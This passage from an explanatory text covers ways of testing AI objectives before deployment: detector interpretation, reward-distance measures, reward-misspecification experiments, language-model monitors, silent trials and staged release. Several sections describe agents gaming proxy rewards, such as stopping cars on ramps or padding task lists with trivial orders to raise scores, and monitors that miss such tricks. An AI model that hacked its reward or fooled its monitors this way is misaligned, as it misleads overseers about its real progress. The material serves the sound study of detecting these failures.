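This argument requires the risks to be largely independent. If all 100 bets depended on the same coin, the owner would have an even chance of losing $75,000, and the package would be worth −$31,250. Security decisions can be linked like this, because one intruder may attack many servers and one flawed model may misjudge them all. A company also has to survive long enough to benefit from the average. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) points out that the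 prospect of being stopped when resources run out changes how a rational agent should act.

The vendor's total also differs from what any single customer gets. If 1,000 companies each faced the server decision once, leaving the servers running would give the higher average, but ransomware would shut down about 20 of the companies, and the other 980 would not compensate them. Thoma raises a related worry about fairness, that users could be held responsible for choices that make sense only from the designer's point of view.

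Others argue that agents should be more cautious than their users. Under Buchak's Risk Principle, someone deciding for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. For instance, a driver whose seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to set off, but not to repair the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that missed gains are harms too, and that giving losses priority already assumes a good deal of risk aversion. In security, it may not even be clear which action is cautious, since isolating a hospital's server could stop a thief but also delay treatment.

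When outsiders bear the losses, the first step is to correct the value of the outcomes. If counting the harm to customers lowers the value of the theft from 50 to 0 and of the ransomware attack from 0 to −100, leaving the server running is worth 88 on average, and even a risk-neutral agent isolates it. Limits on caution settings are still useful if owners won't count those losses. Thoma notes a similar problem with self-driving cars, where everyone might choose a selfish setting although all would prefer that everyone chose a considerate one. A company that leaves infected machines online to avoid an interruption puts other networks at risk in the same way.

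An agent could also ask its owner when the decision is close, but the owner needs enough time and information to answer. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of an Uber test car that alerted its human supervisor only 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018.

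## Testing for a wrong objective before deployment

An agent that asks its owner about close decisions still uses its own objective to judge which decisions are close. If the objective is wrong, the agent may never ask, so owners have to look for the mistake themselves before they deploy the system. They can examine how a detector makes its decisions, compare one reward function with another, watch what a trained agent does, or test the whole system with the people who respond to it.

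### Reading a detector's rules

Testing a detector on a second network or on later data can show that it fails, but not why. Trustee, a program that Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) present in *AI/ML for Network Security*, helps engineers find the reason by fitting a small decision tree to the detector's outputs. It needs a detector that answers queries, a dataset (preferably the training data) and an expert who can interpret the tree. It works in four steps:

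1. Run the detector on the dataset and record its answers, right or wrong.
2. Train a tree to predict those answers from a random sample of the data, typically 30%. Find held-back cases where the tree and the detector disagree, add them to the data, and repeat about 50 times.
3. Keep the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the one whose answers best match the detector's. Prune it to the branches that handle the most cases, for example the top ten.
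4. Repeat the whole process about ten times and choose the tree that agrees most with the others.

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to a neural network meant to recognise traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs), which send data through an encrypted tunnel. The network's published precision and recall were at least 99.9%. Trustee produced a decision tree that matched all of the network's decisions on the test data with just three tests, each on a single byte near the start of a recording. The bytes had nothing to do with VPNs. The ordinary recordings began with a header containing hardware addresses, which about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same position held different kinds of information. Byte 49 was usually a protocol number of 6 or 17 in VPN traffic and part of a hardware address in other traffic, so checking whether it was 17 or less separated the two classes almost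 perfectly.

The tree had perfect fidelity on the test data, but it captured only one set of the shortcuts the network had evidently learned. When the team changed the three bytes in the VPN recordings to look like ordinary traffic, the tree's rules would have misclassified all the recordings, but the network's F1 stayed at 0.955. It fell to 0.398 only when the team scrambled the first 128 bytes.

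A random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 shows a similar gap. The forest detected every test example of Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. Trustee's tree had 899 nodes before pruning, and its first split used the size of the server's largest reply. The team then staged 1,000 new attacks with the same tool, but closed each connection after the server replied. The replies were about as large as before, so the tree's first split should still have identified the attacks, but the forest detected none of them. It had probably also relied on how long the original connections stayed open.

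Trustee is therefore more useful for raising suspicions about a detector than for ruling out faults. Jacobs and colleagues likewise note that one confirmed shortcut shows that a model is untrustworthy, but finding none does not show that it is sound. Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) examined nine published networking models in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* They report that none was credible and trace every fault to the training data. The group includes Trustee's developers and chose the models through an informal survey, so the result is a warning and not an estimate of how common such faults are.

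Trustee can't reveal a badly chosen target. If a company cares about the severity of intrusions but its labels ignore severity, the decision tree may contain only sensible rules for predicting the wrong thing. Pruning can remove the branch that handles a rare attack. The method suits data with meaningful features, and a school would learn little about its gun detector from a tree of questions about single pixels.

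### Comparing rewards without training an agent

The obvious test of a reward function is to train an agent on it and check the agent's behavior. This can take a long time, and bad behavior may come from poor learning instead of a bad reward. An agent can also behave well in the test even though its reward is wrong. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on that reward goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

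Comparing the numbers in two reward functions directly doesn't work either, because very different numbers can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent can wipe an infected server immediately, or isolate it and then repair it.

| Action | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe the infected server | 4 | 4 |
| Isolate the infected server | −1 | 19 |
| Repair the isolated server | 8 | −12 |
| **Total for isolating and repairing** | **7** | **7** |

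Reward 2 seems to encourage isolation and punish repair. But it only adds 20 points when the server enters isolation and takes them back when it leaves. Isolating and repairing earns 7 points under both rewards and wiping earns 4, so the best plan is the same. This kind of change is called potential shaping. In general, it adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ is any number assigned to each state (20 for "isolated" and 0 for the others), and γ is the discount on future rewards, which is 1 in this example. The totals match only because every episode ends with a clean server. If an episode could end during isolation, an agent trained on Reward 2 would do best to stop there with 19 points.

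Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes such differences before comparing two rewards. It first adjusts each reward by adding and subtracting averages over randomly chosen states and actions, which cancels any potential shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over a sample of moves and converts it into a distance:

√((1 − ρ) ÷ 2).

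The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, about 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposites. It can reveal differences that may not show up in a trained agent's behaviour. In one example, two rewards for crossing a small grid lead to the same route if every move succeeds, but the distance between them is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, a detour becomes worthwhile under one of the rewards, because that reward has a large penalty next to the direct route.

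EPIC's result depends on which moves are in the sample. Mirage, a reward designed to show this in a maze, matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. The table compares Mirage with two rewards learned from data. The last column shows how much true reward agents earned after training on each one, and higher is better.

| Reward | Distance from true reward, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | Agent's true score |
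|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from scores | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked like the best of the three rewards when judged on random moves, but it produced by far the worst agent. A network reward that is too high when all the sensors are off could also pass such a test if the sample never includes that state.

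EPIC is designed to ignore how the environment works, so it can also compare rewards on transitions that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate on these transitions because its training data contained nothing like them. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of measures from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), takes the environment into account. These measures remove differences due to potential shaping or to how each reward spreads the same average over an action's possible outcomes. They then rescale both rewards and compute the distance between them.

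A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all possible policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also proved bounds on the loss from using the wrong reward. Suppose an agent switches to a policy that scores at least as high on the wrong reward as its current one. The most it can lose on the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two fixed multiples of the distance. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large one means that a large loss is possible. EPIC gives no such guarantee. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for EPIC.

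STARC needs a simulator or another way to sample what happens after each action, and sampling adds noise. With a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the correct distance was 0 and the maximum was 2. For a random reward, the estimate was 1.38. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but an engineer couldn't use them to set a fixed pass mark.

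Both measures also need a trusted reward to compare against, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and placing more trust in a large group of similar rewards. This helps if the methods produce different errors. If every team uses logs that leave out the same three servers, the learned rewards may be similar and all fail to account for those servers.

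STARC also does not account for an owner's attitude to risk, because it ranks policies by their average reward. The lean defence policy described earlier usually costs $40,000 a year but occasionally costs $5 million. One reward could deduct the policy's actual loss each year, and another could deduct the average loss of $100,000 every year. If each year's loss depends only on the chosen policy and chance, STARC treats the two rewards as identical, although the second never deducts $5 million in a single year.

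### Watching what a trained agent does

A flaw in a reward may do no harm until an agent becomes good enough to exploit it. In an early systematic study of this problem, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments and scored the agents on a separate "true" reward. They then increased the agents' capability, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

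- **Traffic:** The true objective included short commutes, but one proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks let cars merge onto a highway. Larger ones stopped the cars they controlled on the ramp, so highway traffic never had to slow down and the passengers on the ramp stayed stuck.
- **Epidemic:** The proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed them earlier, when the public could see few signs of infection.
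- **Insulin:** The proxy measured medical risk, but the true objective was a poorer patient's total costs. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more, even after counting the hospital visits it avoided.
- **Video game:** The proxy rewarded a pilot for surviving without shooting. More capable agents also earned more of the game's own points, so this proxy did little harm, though some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start.

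For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as networks grew, and in four of those cases it dropped suddenly at a certain size. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even where agents exploited the difference between them. A good test result for one agent is therefore weak evidence about a larger or longer-trained successor, and engineers would have to repeat the test after each upgrade.

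Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the harmful agents without using the true reward. Their detectors compare an unknown agent with a trusted one that people have checked. At intervals during a run, a detector measures how differently the two would act in the same situation. Its score is either the mean or the range of these differences. The table shows how often two of the detectors scored a harmful agent higher than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%.

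| Task and flaw in the reward | Harmful agents | Mean difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, only part of the road measured | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 7 of 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

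Neither detector worked well on every task, and an engineer wouldn't know in advance which to use. The samples were also small. The epidemic task had six harmful and seven acceptable agents, which makes 42 pairs, so 88.1% means 37 correct comparisons. One of the researchers had labelled the agents by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier.

The method needs a trusted agent with reasonable performance. For network defence, this could be a hand-written program like the one that beat the learning agents in CAGE Challenge 4. The detectors measure only how much an agent differs from the trusted one, so they may flag an agent that has found a better defence and miss one that shares a fault with the trusted agent.

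### Language models as monitors

More recent studies often use a language model to check records of another agent's actions for reward hacking. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested six such monitors on 5,021 examples from six public sources. The best had an AUROC of 0.962. The four strongest models with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on records of agents using tools over many steps than on the other sources. The share of hacks they caught was also about 25 to 28 points lower on those records. The sources differ in other ways too, so the length of the records may not be the cause. A security agent's logs would still resemble the multi-step tool-use records more than the others.

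Base rates matter here, as they do for intrusion detectors. One of the leading monitors, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean examples. If 2% of a security agent's runs involved reward hacking and the monitor caught all of them, only about 48% of its alarms would be correct.

A monitor also has to distinguish hacking from ordinary failure, since an agent's score can exceed its real progress in both cases. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested this with agents that had to match orders to delivery records. Their score was the share of listed orders marked complete, so they could raise it by deleting difficult orders or marking unfinished ones as done. The same Gemini model caught 9 of 14 hacking attempts and wrongly flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. A simple program with two rules, one for each trick, caught all 14 attempts and also wrongly flagged one honest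 failure.

The rules could not catch a trick that nobody had anticipated. Kezendirane scripted agents that added irrelevant orders to the list and completed them. An agent that has finished two of four required orders scores 50%, but adding and completing two easy ones raises this to 67%. Gemini usually described the extra work correctly but didn't flag it in any of 30 cases, even when its instructions defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress. A smaller model flagged all 25 cases in the repeat test and none of 25 honest look-alikes, but its explanations described things that had not happened. These are small tests of inexpensive models, and stronger monitors may do better. The results suggest that engineers should test monitors on unfamiliar tricks and check the reasons for each alarm. A security agent scored on the share of alerts it resolves could raise its score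 in the same way, by opening and closing trivial ones.

Developers also search for loopholes before and during training. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training language models, the developers first had agents try to exploit the training tasks, then repaired the weaknesses the agents found. They kept auditing during training and gave confirmed hacks a reward of zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of runs, though the audits may have missed others. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a system of cooperating agents, also describes an audit of tasks before training, but the developers still made 305 fixes across 114 collections of task code during training. Some tasks had leaked their answers, for example by returning the names of hidden tests, and others were broken.

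An audit can also look for when reward hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an auditing agent that searches saved versions of a model for a suspicious habit, then narrows down when it first appeared. This worked in three cases, but they mostly involved obvious habits of wording or structure, and the method may not work for subtler ones.

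### Silent trials and staged release

In a silent trial, a system runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. The trial requires access to the real cameras or network and a separate way to find out what happened. A school district could run a gun detector silently for a month to learn how many alerts each camera would produce and how many reviewers it would need. Plainfield's police unintentionally ran something close to a silent trial when they ignored nearly all of their software's crime predictions.

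A silent trial, in which nobody receives alerts, can't test how people respond to them. At Kenwood High School, the police arrived because a principal had not noticed that the alert had been cancelled, and a silent trial would not have exposed that problem. A silent trial also can't show a feedback loop, because the police don't use the system's predictions to direct patrols.

Agents are harder to test this way because each action changes what happens next. Suppose an agent would have isolated a server at 9:00, but the company left it connected. The log after 9:00 records what the intruder did on a connected server, so it can't show whether the agent's plan would have worked.

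Staged release fills some of these gaps by gradually giving the system real authority. A network agent might first suggest actions for staff to approve, then act alone on a few office laptops, and later manage servers. Hempfield's school took a similar precaution when it kept its older weapons detectors during a pilot. The owners need a way to undo mistakes and should write down in advance what results would justify the next stage. If they choose at random which offices go first, the other offices provide a fair comparison.

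Early stages still can't reveal behaviour that depends on greater authority. If an agent can act only on laptops, its owners can't see whether it would shut down the payment system. A short stage is also unlikely to include a rare disaster, however carefully the owners watch.

### How many threats a test needs

Suppose a detector misses each threat with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it catches n threats in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect test, set this chance to 5%:

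(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

By the rule of three, if a detector catches all n threats, its miss rate is at most about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. The table applies this rule to the earlier example of a school where 1,000 students enter each morning and one in 10,000 carries a knife. On average, a student would bring in a knife once every ten school days, and the table assumes 180 school days a year.

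| Knives caught without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate | Time to encounter them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1.7 years |
| 300 | 1% | 17 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 167 years |

Besides waiting, the school would have to find out about every knife that the scanner missed. Finding 300 knives without relying on the scanner would mean searching about 3 million entries by hand, which would take 25,000 hours at 30 seconds each. By contrast, if 3,000 harmless students pass through without an alarm over three mornings, the school can conclude that the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.1%.

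A good detector can easily fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching 300 threats in a row. If a detector misses one of the 300, its highest plausible miss rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

Testers can stage threats instead of waiting for real ones. Staff could carry test knives past a scanner 300 times in five hours, at one a minute. But 300 passes with the same knife in the same bag are closer to one test than to 300. The same problem affects network tests. The earlier detector misses all 100 intrusions in a bad year and none in other years. Three good years would give it 300 catches in a row, but only three independent observations of whether a year is good or bad. At 95% confidence, bad years could still make up as much as 63% of all years.

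A staged test also covers only the threats that its designers thought of. Suppose a detector has a miss rate of 1% on staged attacks, but one real attack in ten belongs to an unfamiliar family. If it misses 60% of those, as XGBoost did on average in Zaro's experiments, its overall miss rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%.

Testers can therefore use staged threats to check a detector against known kinds of attack instead of waiting years for real ones. Staged threats can't show how often each kind occurs or how an intruder who has studied the detector would try to avoid it.

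### Who checks the test?

Each of these tests depends on a second specification, which may be as wrong as the first. Trustee relies on an expert's judgment of which rules are sensible, reward distances require a reference reward, and a trial requires a pass mark. Owners who forgot about ordinary users when they wrote the reward may forget them again when they write the test. The ground-truth score for network agents has this weakness because, like the sparse rewards, it doesn't count restored machines.

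Writing a complete reference may not be possible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe if it pursues almost any fixed objective based on outcomes. To prevent this, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The result concerns extremely capable agents and has little bearing on a random forest, but it suggests that adding more terms to a reward or a reference will not always be enough.

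A test can be useful without being complete, as long as its mistakes differ from those in the objective. If the reward and the test each have a 20% chance of leaving out something important, and the omissions are independent, the chance that both leave it out is 4%. If the same team copies its assumptions from one to the other, the chance stays at 20%. People can also recognise bad behaviour that they didn't think to prohibit. Someone who sees an agent restore each user's computer every eight steps can object, even if the reward has no penalty for it.

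To keep the tests independent, owners can ask people with different interests to design them, such as the staff who would lose their computers or the pupils whom police might stop. They also need to keep some tests away from the developers. If engineers retrain an agent until it passes a test, that test becomes part of the objective and can no longer check it independently.

Owners can also limit the harm from mistakes that every test misses. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who can't tell whether an AI system shares the designer's objective. The designer restricts the information the system receives and fixes how many cases in each group it acts on, both of which are easier to check than its reasons. Similarly, a company could let an agent isolate no more than ten servers a day, which would limit wrongful isolations to ten a day even if the agent's objective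 were completely wrong. But if an intruder reached 40 servers in one day, the limit would stop a perfectly aligned agent from isolating 30 of them that day.
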